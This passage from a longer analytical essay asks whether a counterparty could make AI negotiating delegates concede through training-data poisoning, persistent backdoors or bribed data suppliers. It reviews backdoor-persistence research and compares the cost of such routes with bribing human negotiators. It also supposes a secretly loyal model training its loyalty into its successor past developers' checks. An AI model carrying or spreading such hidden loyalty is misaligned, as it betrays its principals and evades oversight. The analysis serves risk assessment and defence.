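Finally, the counterparty has to check that it got what it paid for. If it has access to the delegate, it can test a concession on cue fairly easily. If honest prices vary as much as in the auditor's case, about four trial negotiations would give it an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 15, while a tilt of 5 would take roughly 30, the same number the auditor needs. A standing loyalty might not affect the price and might appear only in the terms of a deal that nobody has thought of yet, so no short series of trials could confirm it.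 *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats the buyer's need to check as grounds for hope, because any method that lets an attacker confirm a loyalty might also let a defender find it.

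## Whether the influence lasts until the negotiation

A counterparty that pays for seeded articles or altered dialogues benefits only when the principal sends the affected delegate to negotiate, perhaps a year or more later. Before then, the developer filters the planted text, mixes it with clean data and trains the model further. Another company may customize the model for a client, or a newer model may replace it. Finally, the principal adds its own instructions. Any of these steps can weaken the influence.

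### Filters and clean data

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text planted in comments on other people's web pages would reach a training dataset. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. The researchers inserted test comments into stored copies of such pages, to avoid disturbing real sites. The software that converts pages to plain text kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Planted text would therefore get into the dataset from about one page in 750 (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013).

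Most of that loss comes from pages that don't accept comments. If someone posted only on pages that do, each comment would have a 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, chance of getting into the dataset, and they would need roughly 6,300 comments to get 250 in. That is close to the 5,000 articles in the rough calculation for CulturaX.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed strange-looking material, such as text meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived. Rewriting would therefore probably be a bigger obstacle to a counterparty that plants an odd cue than to one that praises itself in ordinary prose.

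Clean data doesn't reliably dilute the poisoned data that gets through. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and finds that clean data sometimes had no effect, sometimes weakened the planted behavior, and sometimes tied it more closely to its cue. In the paper's own experiments, poisoned examples that did little or nothing alone taught the model a cue-dependent trait once the researchers added clean ones. A plausible explanation is that the clean examples show the model how to behave when the cue is absent, which makes the cue stand out.

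Training on clean text after the poisoned data weakens a backdoor slowly. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of further clean pretraining, so each doubling of the clean text lowered it by about the same amount.

### What survives safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, drew attention to whether backdoors survive later training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which they provoked bad behavior and trained against it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites the work as evidence that such behavior can "survive some later tuning".

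In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues objected that Hubinger and colleagues had implanted the behavior by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which a real attacker might not be able to do. A corrupt firm that customizes delegates could do it, but someone who seeds web pages could not.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then fine-tuned the models for helpfulness and safety. They tried to make the models produce gibberish, repeat confidential instructions, obey harmful requests, or prefer one product to another, such as HP printers to Epson. All the effects persisted after fine-tuning except obedience to harmful requests. Gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

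Getting a delegate to repeat its instructions would matter a great deal in a negotiation, because a seller's instructions may include the lowest price it will accept. A preference for a product would only bias the delegate's choices. But poisoning 0.1% of a dataset as large as CulturaX would take millions of documents.

The results from Graf and colleagues are less encouraging for a buyer who wants to tilt a model's preferences. They pretrained models on text that favored Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the text raised its preference for the chosen company from 52.5% to 71.5% on comparisons it had not seen. After clean fine-tuning, the preference fell to 54.0%, against 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. With only three pairs of companies and 20 test comparisons for each, the remaining difference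 could be noise. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. When the planted text didn't imitate a chatbot conversation, as a company's articles normally wouldn't, no measurable effect survived in the largest model.

Zhang and colleagues found that preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so model size alone can't explain the difference. The two teams used different planted text and fine-tuning data, and neither study shows which of these mattered.

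Backdoors seem to last better. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models from scratch on poisoned data, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. A cue in the prompt could still make an agent run an attacker's command. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, a cue made of ordinary text worked at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% for a rare string. In the smallest model, the ordinary cue worked on only 13.1% of prompts, so the problem here was worse in the larger model.

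If the tries are independent, these figures imply average success rates per try of at least 8% for the ordinary cue and 0.35% for the rare one. The true rates could be much higher if the cue almost always worked on some prompts. A counterparty with only one treaty to negotiate might get just a few tries. Hu and colleagues also tested only a fixed command and leave open whether behavior that adapts to the situation would last as well. A delegate would need such behavior to lower its price gradually and give reasons.

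In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that clean training could almost entirely disable a backdoor, which seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. They used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. With about 90 poisoned examples, it worked over 90% of the time, but later training on clean ratings reduced its success to nearly zero. When they also poisoned up to 1% of the ratings used in one common training method, the backdoor worked almost every time, even with fewer poisoned fine-tuning examples. A counterparty that can pay both a seller of dialogues and a group of raters may therefore succeed where paying only one would fail.

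Safety training is probably best at removing behavior it directly trains against. In the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Sanderson and colleagues, the backdoor that disappeared had made the model obey harmful requests, and the later training included such requests with safer answers. Safety training doesn't usually include examples of holding out for 80, so a planted price concession might survive it, though nobody has tested one.

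### Customization for a client

When a company adapts a general model for purchasing by training it on clean examples of the work, that training could overwrite the counterparty's changes. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *BadAgent* by planting backdoors in agents with 6 to 13 billion parameters, then fine-tuning them on clean data for online shopping or for operating a computer. The backdoors still worked 90% to 100% of the time.

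But Wang and colleagues used half of the original task data to plant the backdoor and only 30% for the clean training. The publisher of a base model could use that much data to plant a backdoor, but a bribed writer could not. The backdoored base models in *Malice in Agentland* were also trained on data that was a quarter or half poisoned.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding models, and at first the cue triggered it every time. They then trained the models on 5,000 clean recordings of other coding tasks, which reduced the backdoor's success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Subsequent reinforcement learning on coding tasks barely changed those rates.

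They explain the erosion by looking at how clean training changes the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the behavior the attacker planted. Let *g*_b be the direction in which that loss rises fastest as the weights change, and *g*_c the same for the clean task. A small training step of size η on the clean task changes the backdoor's loss by about −η(*g*_b · *g*_c). Clean training therefore reinforces the backdoor if the two directions mostly agree, making the product positive, and erodes it if they conflict, making the product negative.

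Customization by an honest firm, like reinforcement learning, would probably remove a planted tendency to concede faster than a planted tendency to leak information. Examples of good bargaining teach the model to hold out, and it may apply some of that lesson even when the cue is present.

An attacker can make a backdoor more likely to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored models further before handing them over, without access to the client's data. This raised the backdoor's success rate after all the clean training from 20% to 76% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 8% to 36% in the largest. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports success rates two to four times higher for a backdoor designed to persist. It also finds that methods meant to stop a model from forgetting old skills help preserve the backdoor, so a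 client who asks for a delegate that keeps all its general abilities may also be helping to preserve a backdoor.

### When a newer model takes over

Developers replace their models quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's frontier model during Project Deal in December 2025, and by June 2026 the company had issued the system card for Claude Fable 5. If a counterparty influences one model, the principal may have switched to a newer one by the negotiation.

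Text on the open web can also influence the next model. Its developer can collect the same articles again, and even if the site has closed, old copies may remain in Common Crawl's archive. One payment can therefore influence several generations of models from several developers. But each developer filters the data again, which may remove the articles, and by then other people may have written more on the subject, which may dilute their effect.

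A change made in one fine-tuning run exists only in that model's weights, and it disappears when the developer stops using them. It can carry over to a new model if the developer reuses the poisoned dataset, builds the new model from the old weights, or trains it on the old model's outputs. Building on existing weights is common. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor made by giving Kimi K2.5 a lot of further training.

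A backdoor doesn't always survive distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an older one (the teacher). *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors didn't reliably pass from teacher to student, but that an attacker could build one that did. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), backdoors that made a model refuse requests passed only weakly when the student learned from the teacher's text alone. They passed much more strongly when the student also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word or part of a word. A developer has those probabilities for its own models, so backdoors may pass more strongly when a company distills its own model than when a rival trains on that model's answers.

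*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines where the student model's behavior comes from. The teacher models refused any request that contained a cue. The researchers trained smaller student models on the teachers' answers to 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the cue. The students refused requests containing the cue between 16% and 97% of the time, depending on the model family and where the cue appeared in the prompt.

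The researchers also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human answers and adding the refusal to the 150 cued prompts. With one placement of the cue, two of the three model families learned the backdoor almost as well as they had from a teacher. Much of what looks like inheritance from the teacher can therefore come from the examples. Earlier work that Sumit and colleagues cite found that a backdoor with an ordinary rare cue doesn't pass to the student if the cue never appears in the prompts.

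If the developer trains the next delegate on records of the current one's negotiations, a counterparty can get its cue into the training data by using it when it negotiates. Frequent use would make the next delegate more likely to inherit the influence, unless the developer keeps only the negotiations that ended with good prices.

General traits can pass to a successor even through data that doesn't mention them, which researchers call subliminal learning. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed this through ten generations of models in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned a model to name the owl when asked to choose an animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers alone, had that copy produce numbers for the next, and so on. The original model never mentioned owls, but the fine-tuned model mentioned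 them in every answer, the next generation in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%.

That is remarkably persistent for a trait with no visible trace in the training data. But every generation started from the same base model, and earlier attempts to pass traits between different models through number sequences mostly failed, so a developer that pretrains each new model from scratch would probably stop the trait from being passed on. The researchers also chose two of their three chains because the first model produced unusually usable data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by adjusting a small add-on instead of all the weights.

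### The principal's instructions

Vo and colleagues also found that changing a model's instructions can suppress a trait by accident. They had trained every generation under the model's default instructions. With those instructions, the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in 38 of 180 answers. They mentioned owls in 3 answers when told to act as ChatGPT, and in none without instructions. Measurements of the models' internal activity still showed a trace of the trait, so the change had not erased it. The first models, which had learned the preference directly, still named owls in at least 75% of answers without the instructions.

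A counterparty with only weak influence over a delegate could therefore lose it because of wording it can't predict. The principal can also limit the damage deliberately. If she knows that comparable goods sell for about 80, she can forbid any sale below 78 without her approval and have other software enforce the rule. This would block a drop to 65 or 75, whatever its cause. It would help much less with a one-off deal between two communities, which has no market price, or with a delegate that concedes terms the instructions don't mention.

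### The chance that every step works

The counterparty succeeds only if the planted material enters the training set (*I*), the model learns from it (*L*), the effect survives until the talks (*S*), and the principal uses that model (*U*). The probability of all four is

P(*I*) × P(*L* | *I*) × P(*S* | *I*, *L*) × P(*U* | *I*, *L*, *S*),

where each factor assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Nobody has measured all four for a negotiating delegate. The figures in the table are invented to show how the routes differ.

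| Route | Included | Learned | Survives | Right model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling dialogues to one developer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| Seeding public text | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.024 |
| Publishing a backdoored base model | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| Corrupting the firm that customizes the client's delegate | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 |

Selling dialogues raises the second factor most, because they show the model exactly what to do. Seeded text competes with everything else written on the subject, and clean fine-tuning may remove most of its effect, but it raises the last factor because it can reach several developers' models at once. The publisher of a base model can check that a backdoor works before releasing the model, but the backdoor could still fail if the client's own training removes it or the principal picks another model. If the publisher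 built the backdoor to last and its chance of survival rose to 0.7, the product would rise to 0.07.

The customizing firm does much better than the others because it works late in the process and for a known client, so few later steps can undo the change. Different figures would change the order of the first three rows, but the firm would probably stay well ahead.

Even a combined probability of 0.045 may be enough for a large seller. The steel company that would gain $25 million a year from a 5% higher price could expect about $1.1 million a year at those odds, before counting the risk of exposure. If the influence fails, the company can still bargain normally.

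### Negotiations many generations away

The delegates that Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine dividing up galaxies could come many generations after any model that a counterparty can influence today. If a share *r* of the influence passes from each generation to the next, roughly *r*ⁿ of it remains after *n* replacements. After 20 replacements, about 12% remains if *r* = 0.9, and about one part in a million if *r* = 0.5.

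In the later generations of the owl experiment, each model kept about 93% of its predecessor's rate. At that pace, the 21% at generation ten would fall to 10% at generation twenty and about 1% at generation fifty. But the decay was slowing, and Vo and colleagues can't say whether the rate would level off above zero. Real developers will also change their methods and base models over such a period, and any such change could end the inheritance.

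Paying once for altered dialogues is therefore a very poor way to influence a distant negotiation. A state or a church that keeps publishing for decades has a better chance, because each new model can learn from its text. Models might also pass an early bias on to later models, since they write a growing share of the text on the web. If today's models describe one community's doctrines as negotiable, later models may learn to do so from that text, even after the original articles have disappeared.

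Banerjee and Aarne count an AI system that interferes with its successor's training among the possible attackers. A secretly loyal model that helped to build the next one could deliberately try to train the loyalty in again. If it succeeded, *r* would stay close to 1. Nobody has demonstrated this, and the model would have to get past the developer's staff and any honest models checking its work.

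The influence might not have to last until the negotiation if an earlier agreement binds later delegates. Suppose a compromised delegate agrees next year that a particular body will settle all future disputes between two communities, or will train the delegates for both sides. The influence then only has to last until the delegate makes that agreement. A community that expects to bargain over the far future would have reason to check such agreements at least as carefully as it checks the delegate it eventually sends.

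## How it compares with bribing a human negotiator

A buyer that wants a human negotiator to accept less can offer that person money. An AI delegate has no use for money, so the buyer has to pay someone who helps train it, or publish text that it may learn from. Economists have a fairly good account of what determines the price of an ordinary bribe, and court records contain some actual prices. One can use these to estimate when a buyer would do better to compromise an AI delegate than to bribe a human negotiator.

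### The smallest bribe an agent will accept

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying police officers and other enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would have something to lose. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture 2*, a set of slides from an MIT course, reduces the argument to one equation. Let *w* be the agent's wage, *v* what the agent could earn in another job, *b* the bribe and *p* the chance of detection. An agent who takes the bribe ends up with *v* if somebody detects it and *w* + *b* if nobody does. Taking it is no better than refusing when

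*w* = *pv* + (1 − *p*)(*w* + *b*), or *w* − *v* = *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If the chance of detection is 10%, an employer that wants its negotiator to refuse a bribe of 50,000 has to make the job worth 450,000 more than the negotiator's next best one.

The same reasoning gives the smallest bribe an agent will accept. Call the value of the lost job *J* (which is *w* − *v*), the legal penalty *F*, and the moral cost *m*, meaning the money it would take to overcome the agent's conscience. An agent who can keep the bribe even after detection will accept anything above

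*p*(*J* + *F*) + *m*.

In Olken's version, a detected agent also loses the bribe, so the minimum bribe rises to [*p*(*J* + *F*) + *m*]/(1 − *p*). Suppose a negotiator has a job worth 400,000 more than the alternative (*J*), a possible fine of 100,000 (*F*) and a moral cost of 20,000 (*m*). At a 10% chance of detection (*p*), the minimum is 70,000 if the negotiator keeps the bribe when caught and about 78,000 if not. Some people's moral cost is so high that no realistic offer would work.

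A delegate has no job to lose and no money to gain, so the formula applies to the people who train it, and some of them may be cheap to bribe. Suppose a contract worker like Katya, who wrote training examples for Mercor, has a job worth only 5,000 more than her alternative, but faces the same fine and moral cost as the negotiator. The minimum bribe drops from 70,000 to 30,500. If the chance of detection is also just 2%, because nobody connects a poor sale in March with a dialogue written the previous year, the minimum drops to 22,100, nearly all of which is the moral cost.

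A supplier could make its workers more expensive to bribe by paying them more, but it has little reason to do so, because the principal bears the loss when a delegate concedes too much. Becker and Stigler proposed a partial solution to the cost of high wages. As Olken describes it, the employer sells the job for the amount by which it overpays, so the worker ends up with an ordinary income but still loses a lot if dismissed. The employer can then spend less on audits, because a large enough loss deters people even when detection is unlikely. But once it has collected a large entry fee, it may be tempted to fire people without cause. A data firm that withheld part of a writer's pay until the delegate had worked well for a year would face the same temptation.

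In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole modeled an employer, an agent and a supervisor who sometimes finds evidence that the agent would like to hide. If hiding it is worth 50,000 to the agent, the agent can offer the supervisor up to that amount, so the employer has to pay the supervisor at least that much for reporting it. Reviewers at a data firm play the supervisor's role. A reviewer who gets nothing extra for finding a suspicious dialogue is a poor safeguard against a corrupt writer who stands to earn 30,000.

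Supervisors can also fail without a bribe. Olken describes an experiment in which nurses at Indian public health centers had to use time clocks and faced fines for absence. Their attendance rose by as much as 24 percentage points in the first six months. Then they began reporting many more excused absences, the district administration did nothing about it, and the effect had vanished 16 months after the experiment started.

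Real officials respond to the chance of detection, although less than a simple reading of the formula suggests. In Indonesia, Olken told some villages that government auditors would definitely check their road projects, up from the usual 4% chance. The share of the money that went missing fell by about 8 percentage points, to roughly 19%. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but mostly poor paperwork that couldn't justify a punishment. Relatives of village officials and project heads also became more likely to get paid work on the roads. *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) describes a similar pattern across the research, in which anti-corruption policies often become less effective as officials find other methods.

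A bribed negotiator who hears that auditors are checking prices can start conceding on delivery dates instead. An AI delegate trained to make one particular concession can't switch like this, although one with a general loyalty to the other side might.

### What bribes cost

The OECD's *Foreign Bribery Report* (2014) analyzed 427 penalties for foreign bribery imposed since 1999. The bribes averaged 10.9% of the transaction value and 34.5% of the profits. The 10.9% figure is based on only 55 cases. In 29 of them the bribe was under 5% of the transaction value, and these were by far the largest deals, averaging $834 million. Across all 55 deals, bribes can't have exceeded about 7% of the total value.

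Later research with a larger sample also points to a lower figure. In *What determines the return to bribery*, Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis collected 195 prominent cases that came to light between 1975 and 2015 and involved companies listed on 24 stock markets. The average bribe was 4.6% of the project's size, and the median was 2.6%.

These percentages are a poor guide to the price of a small concession, because most bribes in such samples paid for something much bigger. In the OECD's cases, 57% of the bribes were meant to win public contracts. A 10.9% bribe on a sale at 80 would be 8.7, so a buyer would lose money by paying it to lower the price by 5.

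The recipient's share of the benefit is a better measure. In *Foreign Bribery*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin estimated from 143 American enforcement actions between 1978 and 2013 that recipients get 17.8% of the value of what the bribe buys. At that rate, a concession of 5 would cost the buyer about 0.9, and the steel company that would gain $25 million a year from a 5% higher price would pay about $4.5 million a year.

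Cheung and colleagues found a very different split, with the company in their median case keeping only 10.7% of the combined gains and the official getting almost 90%. They measured the company's gain by how its share price moved when it won the contract, and counted any fall as zero gain. Share prices fall for many unrelated reasons, and each fall makes the official appear to have taken everything. The estimate by Karpoff and colleagues is probably a better guide to what a briber expects to pay. Both studies cover only bribery that came to light.

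Bribery seems to be profitable for companies, at least before anyone finds out. Cheung and colleagues illustrate their method with reports that the British defense company BAE Systems paid $179 million to an adviser of South Africa's defense minister over a $2.5 billion contract for fighter aircraft. On news of the contract, BAE's market value rose by a total of $1,484 million more than general market movements would explain, or $8.30 for each dollar of the bribe. Across their sample, each extra dollar in bribes was associated with an extra $6 to $9 in company value. This correlation may largely reflect companies paying larger bribes when there was more to win.

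Karpoff and colleagues put the chance of getting caught at 6.4% a year. They estimate that the average bribe would remain profitable unless penalties were 8.3 times as high or the annual chance of detection rose to 52.8%. The minority of companies that also faced charges of financial fraud lost 33.1% of their share value on average, compared with 2.6% for the others. A buyer that hid a payment to a data firm in false accounts could therefore lose far more from the false accounts than from the bribe.

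The harm to the principal can be much larger than the bribe. Shleifer and Vishny (1993) argue in *Corruption* that the need for secrecy makes bribery much more distorting and costly than a tax. Suppose a lower price would gain the buyer 5 and cost the seller 5, while a vague warranty clause would gain the buyer 4 and cost the seller 10. In an open negotiation, the parties would favor the lower price, because the buyer gains as much as the seller loses. A buyer that has to hide its influence may choose the clause, because clauses are harder to compare than prices. The same would apply to a buyer deciding what to plant in a delegate.

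### A bribed person and a compromised delegate

The table compares a bribed negotiator with the two main ways of influencing a delegate's training.

| | Bribed negotiator | Bribed supplier or employee | Seeded public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | The negotiator, and often a go-between | At least one person with access to the training | Nobody on the seller's side |
| Who could break the bargain, confess or blackmail the buyer | The negotiator and any go-between | The person who took the money | The buyer's own staff or agency |
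| Fit with the actual deal | Good, because a person can improvise | Poor for a fixed concession, better for a loyalty | Loose |
| Negotiations affected | Those the negotiator handles | All those that use the delegate or model | All those that use any model trained on the text |
| Evidence left behind | Payments, messages and memories | Payments, altered data and the model's weights | The text itself |
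| Whether investigators can copy and retest the suspect | No | Yes, if somebody kept the model | Yes, if somebody kept the model |

No court will enforce a bribe, so the buyer has to trust the person it pays. Legislators can go back on a corrupt deal, which Cheung and colleagues mention as one proposed explanation for why the bribes they take are so small compared with the favors they do. A buyer dealing with a human negotiator can at least pay half in advance and half after the signing. If it bribes a data firm's employee, it may have to wait a year to see any result. Even then, it may not know whether the price is disappointing because the employee changed nothing or because later training removed the change.

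Once altered, the delegate can't ask for a second payment or develop a guilty conscience. This gives the buyer limited protection, because few bribes come to light because of a guilty conscience. Only 2% of the OECD's cases began with a whistleblower. About a third began when a company or individual reported itself, and the companies that did so had mostly discovered the bribery through internal audits (31%) or checks before a merger (28%). Such checks look at the buyer's own accounts and could turn up a payment to a data firm's employee as easily as one to a negotiator.

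The buyer's own people are also a risk, whether it bribes a negotiator or tampers with an AI delegate's training. In 53% of the OECD's cases, managers or the chief executive of the paying company knew about the bribe or approved it, and 304 of the 427 cases involved an intermediary such as a sales agent or a shell company. A buyer that compromises a supplier would probably need such people too, and someone who understands how models learn. Seeding public text requires less secrecy, because the buyer can tell its agency openly what it wants.

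A change of government can expose a bribe years later. Cheung and colleagues report that most of their cases came to light through an investigation of the official, typically after a new government took over or enforcement changed for another reason. Similarly, a new owner of a data firm or a new head of security might review old training work. But the 42 foreign-bribery cases that ended in 2013 had taken an average of 7.3 years to conclude, according to the OECD, while Anthropic's models now stay at the frontier for only months. Unless somebody has kept the old weights and training data, they may be gone before a trial starts, whereas a bribed negotiator could still testify.

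If the weights do survive, investigators can put the same delegate through the same negotiation a thousand times, changing only the buyer's name, and the delegate won't remember the earlier attempts. They can't do this with a human negotiator, who would know after the first interview what they suspected.

Corruption among people is harder to detect when it is widespread, and the same may be true of delegates. Olken includes a simple model in which the chance of detection is 1 − *c*, where *c* is the share of officials who are corrupt, so a corrupt official is less likely to be caught as corruption spreads. If every steel producer uses the same compromised model, an auditor who compares one producer's prices with the others' will find nothing odd, because they have all made the same concession to the same buyer. The auditor would have to compare what that buyer pays with what other buyers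 pay.

### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a concession is worth 5 to the buyer in each deal, as when a seller settles for 75 instead of 80. If a bribed negotiator delivers it with probability 0.8, the bribe is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 before costs. A planted concession works only if the material gets into the model and takes effect (probability 0.3), the effect survives later training (0.5), and the seller in a given deal uses that model (0.7). The combined probability is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.105, so the planted concession is worth 0.105 × 5 = 0.525 in one deal and 105 across 200 deals.

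Successfully bribing human negotiators in 200 deals would be worth 200 × 4 = 800, so the planted concession isn't necessarily better at that scale. Its advantage is that the buyer pays and takes the main legal risk only once.

Suppose each bribe costs 1, about a fifth of the gain, and has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the buyer 20. The expected penalty is 1, which leaves a net gain of 2 per deal. Planting the concession costs 20 and has a 10% chance of being exposed, which would cost the buyer 200, so the expected penalty is another 20. Over *n* deals, the buyer's expected net gain is 0.525*n* − 40, which is negative until the 77th deal and reaches 65 after 200.

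If the bribes had nothing to do with one another, 200 of them would bring in 400, far more than 65. But an investigation into one bribe would probably lead to the others. Suppose the buyer has to stop at the first exposure. With a 5% risk each time, it would get through about 20 deals on average, and its expected gain over *n* deals would be

2 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)/0.05,

which levels off at 40. The planted concession overtakes bribery at the 153rd deal.

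The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. In the fourth row, one sales manager handles all 200 deals for a bribe of 200, with a 25% chance of exposure after the last deal, at a cost of 200. In the fifth, the bribe is also 200, with a 20% chance of exposure at a cost of 500. The costs of planting are the same in every row.

| Situation | Expected gain from bribery | Expected gain from a planted concession |
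|---|---|---|
| One deal, concession worth 5 | 2 | −39.5 |
| 200 deals with 200 negotiators, 5% risk per bribe | 40 | 65 |
| 200 deals with 200 negotiators, 2% risk per bribe | 128 | 65 |
| 200 deals with one sales manager | 550 | 65 |
| One deal, concession worth 1,000 | 500 | 65 |

Planting works better than bribery in only one of the five cases, where the buyer faces many separate negotiators and bribing each one carries a substantial risk. Lowering the risk per bribe from 5% to 2% reverses that result. A buyer with one large supplier would do much better to bribe the person in charge of its account.

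The scheme is also a gamble, despite its average of 65. The first two probabilities, 0.3 and 0.5, concern the model, so they don't vary from deal to deal. In 85% of cases the planted concession works in none of the deals, and the buyer has spent its 20 and broken the law for nothing. In the other 15%, it works in about 140 of the 200 deals and brings in around 700. A large trading company could try this with several models and expect one to succeed, but a community preparing for a single treaty gets only one attempt.

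The result is just as sensitive to the cost of exposure. Investigators who find a planted concession expose it for every seller that used the model, and all of those sellers may demand their money back. If exposure cost 850 instead of 200, the expected gain from 200 deals would be zero.

Bribery looks best in the single very large deal, but the assumed 80% chance of delivery is doubtful there. States don't usually let one person settle a treaty. If several negotiators check each other's work and a ministry reviews the text, one bribe may achieve little. At the fifth row's costs, bribery and planting would have the same expected value if the bribe had a 36.5% chance of working, since 0.365 × 1,000 − 300 = 65. Below that, planting would be the better choice, though it would have only a 10.5% chance of working.

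If the seller sends only an AI delegate, there is no human negotiator to bribe. The closest substitute is the firm that customized the delegate. In the chain of probabilities for the different routes, corrupting that firm had an invented 62% chance of working. At a total cost of 300, it would bring in an expected 320 from the large deal, about five times as much as the planted concession. AI delegates may therefore shift much of the bribery in important negotiations toward a few firms that principals rarely think of as their representatives.

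### Which laws apply

International bribery law would cover very little tampering with a delegate's training. Under the OECD's anti-bribery convention, a company commits foreign bribery when it offers an "undue pecuniary or other advantage" to a foreign public official to win business or gain another improper advantage. A delegate isn't an official and receives no advantage, so changing its training isn't bribery under this definition, even if it negotiates for a ministry. Paying the ministry's engineer to change it would be bribery. Employees of state-owned companies also count as officials, so an engineer who fine-tunes a state oil company's delegate presumably would too. Such employees were the recipients in 27% of the OECD's cases and received about 80% of the money.

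The main American statute, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, has a similar scope. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016), it covers "anything of value", including payments through third parties, but doesn't forbid accepting a bribe. Congress filled much of that gap in 2023 with a separate law that bars foreign officials from demanding or accepting bribes.

Enforcement is patchy. By the end of 2024, courts and prosecutors in the convention's member countries had imposed criminal penalties for foreign bribery on at least 752 individuals and 315 companies, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). Sixteen of the 46 countries had reported no penalties of any kind. The number of individuals criminally penalized each year had fallen from about 30 to about 22.

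Fines often take back only part of the profit from a bribe. In 17 of the 37 cases where the OECD's 2014 report could compare the two, the monetary penalties were less than half of the profit. But 80 of the 263 individuals in the report went to prison, and that risk may deter the manager who has to approve the payment more than anything that happens to the company.

Paying an employee of a private data firm to alter training dialogues is also a bribe, since the employee takes money to betray an employer. Lawyers call this commercial bribery, and Britain's Bribery Act covers it directly. The United States has no general federal law against it, but many states have one. Federal prosecutors can also rely on fraud law, which covers schemes that use bribes or kickbacks to deprive an employer of an employee's honest services. If the data firm's owners take the money, they haven't betrayed an employer,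 so prosecutors would more likely treat it as ordinary fraud against the customer, who paid for honest training data and didn't get it.

A hacker who breaks into a supplier's systems and changes files has plainly violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act is harder to apply to an employee who already has permission to open the files. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people don't exceed their authorized access merely by using it for an improper purpose. But the act also forbids intentionally causing damage without authorization, and defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data. Prosecutors could argue that permission to edit dialogues doesn't include permission to sabotage them. They might make the same argument against someone who publishes a base model with a hidden backdoor, although the victims downloaded the model voluntarily.

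If the principal mainly wants its money back, the choice of route could matter a great deal. Under English law, a seller whose negotiator secretly took a bribe from the buyer can usually cancel the contract. The seller doesn't have to prove that the bribe changed the price, because courts presume that it did. But in 2025 the UK Supreme Court confirmed that claims of this kind require the person who took the bribe to owe the principal a fiduciary duty, a strict duty of loyalty. A negotiator owes that duty, but a contract worker who writes dialogues for a data firm almost certainly doesn't owe it to a company that later uses the model. The seller might still sue the buyer for fraud or conspiracy, but would probably have to show what an honest delegate would have got. A firm that customizes a delegate for one client might owe that client a fiduciary duty, and the client could strengthen its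 position by writing a duty of loyalty into the contract.

Foreign-agent laws add obligations when a state is behind the influence. The American registration and labeling rules that applied to Clock Tower X don't forbid the work itself. A separate criminal statute applies to people who act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the attorney general. A data firm employee who altered dialogues on a foreign ministry's orders might violate that statute even if they acted out of conviction and received no money.

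A company can usually pay for openly published text lawfully, including praise of itself. It faces legal trouble if it lies about its products or its competitors, pays for reviews falsely presented as independent, or breaks into other people's websites to post its text. Advertising law developed to protect people who read claims, and courts have not settled how it applies to claims that reach a buyer mainly through a model. If the articles are true and appear under the company's own name, a principal whose delegate conceded too much to that company would have little basis for suing.

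## What records of the training data would reveal

A principal that doubts its delegate could ask the vendor what data went into the training. Security specialists use "provenance" to mean the record of where training data and models came from and who changed them. Good provenance can expose several kinds of tampering, but even an accurate record misses others, because some harmful data has an ordinary history.

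### Origin, alteration, completeness and content

An auditor with access to the records can ask where each item came from, whether anyone has altered it since, whether the records list all the data that went into the model, and whether the content itself is harmful. A reassuring answer to one of these questions doesn't imply a reassuring answer to another.

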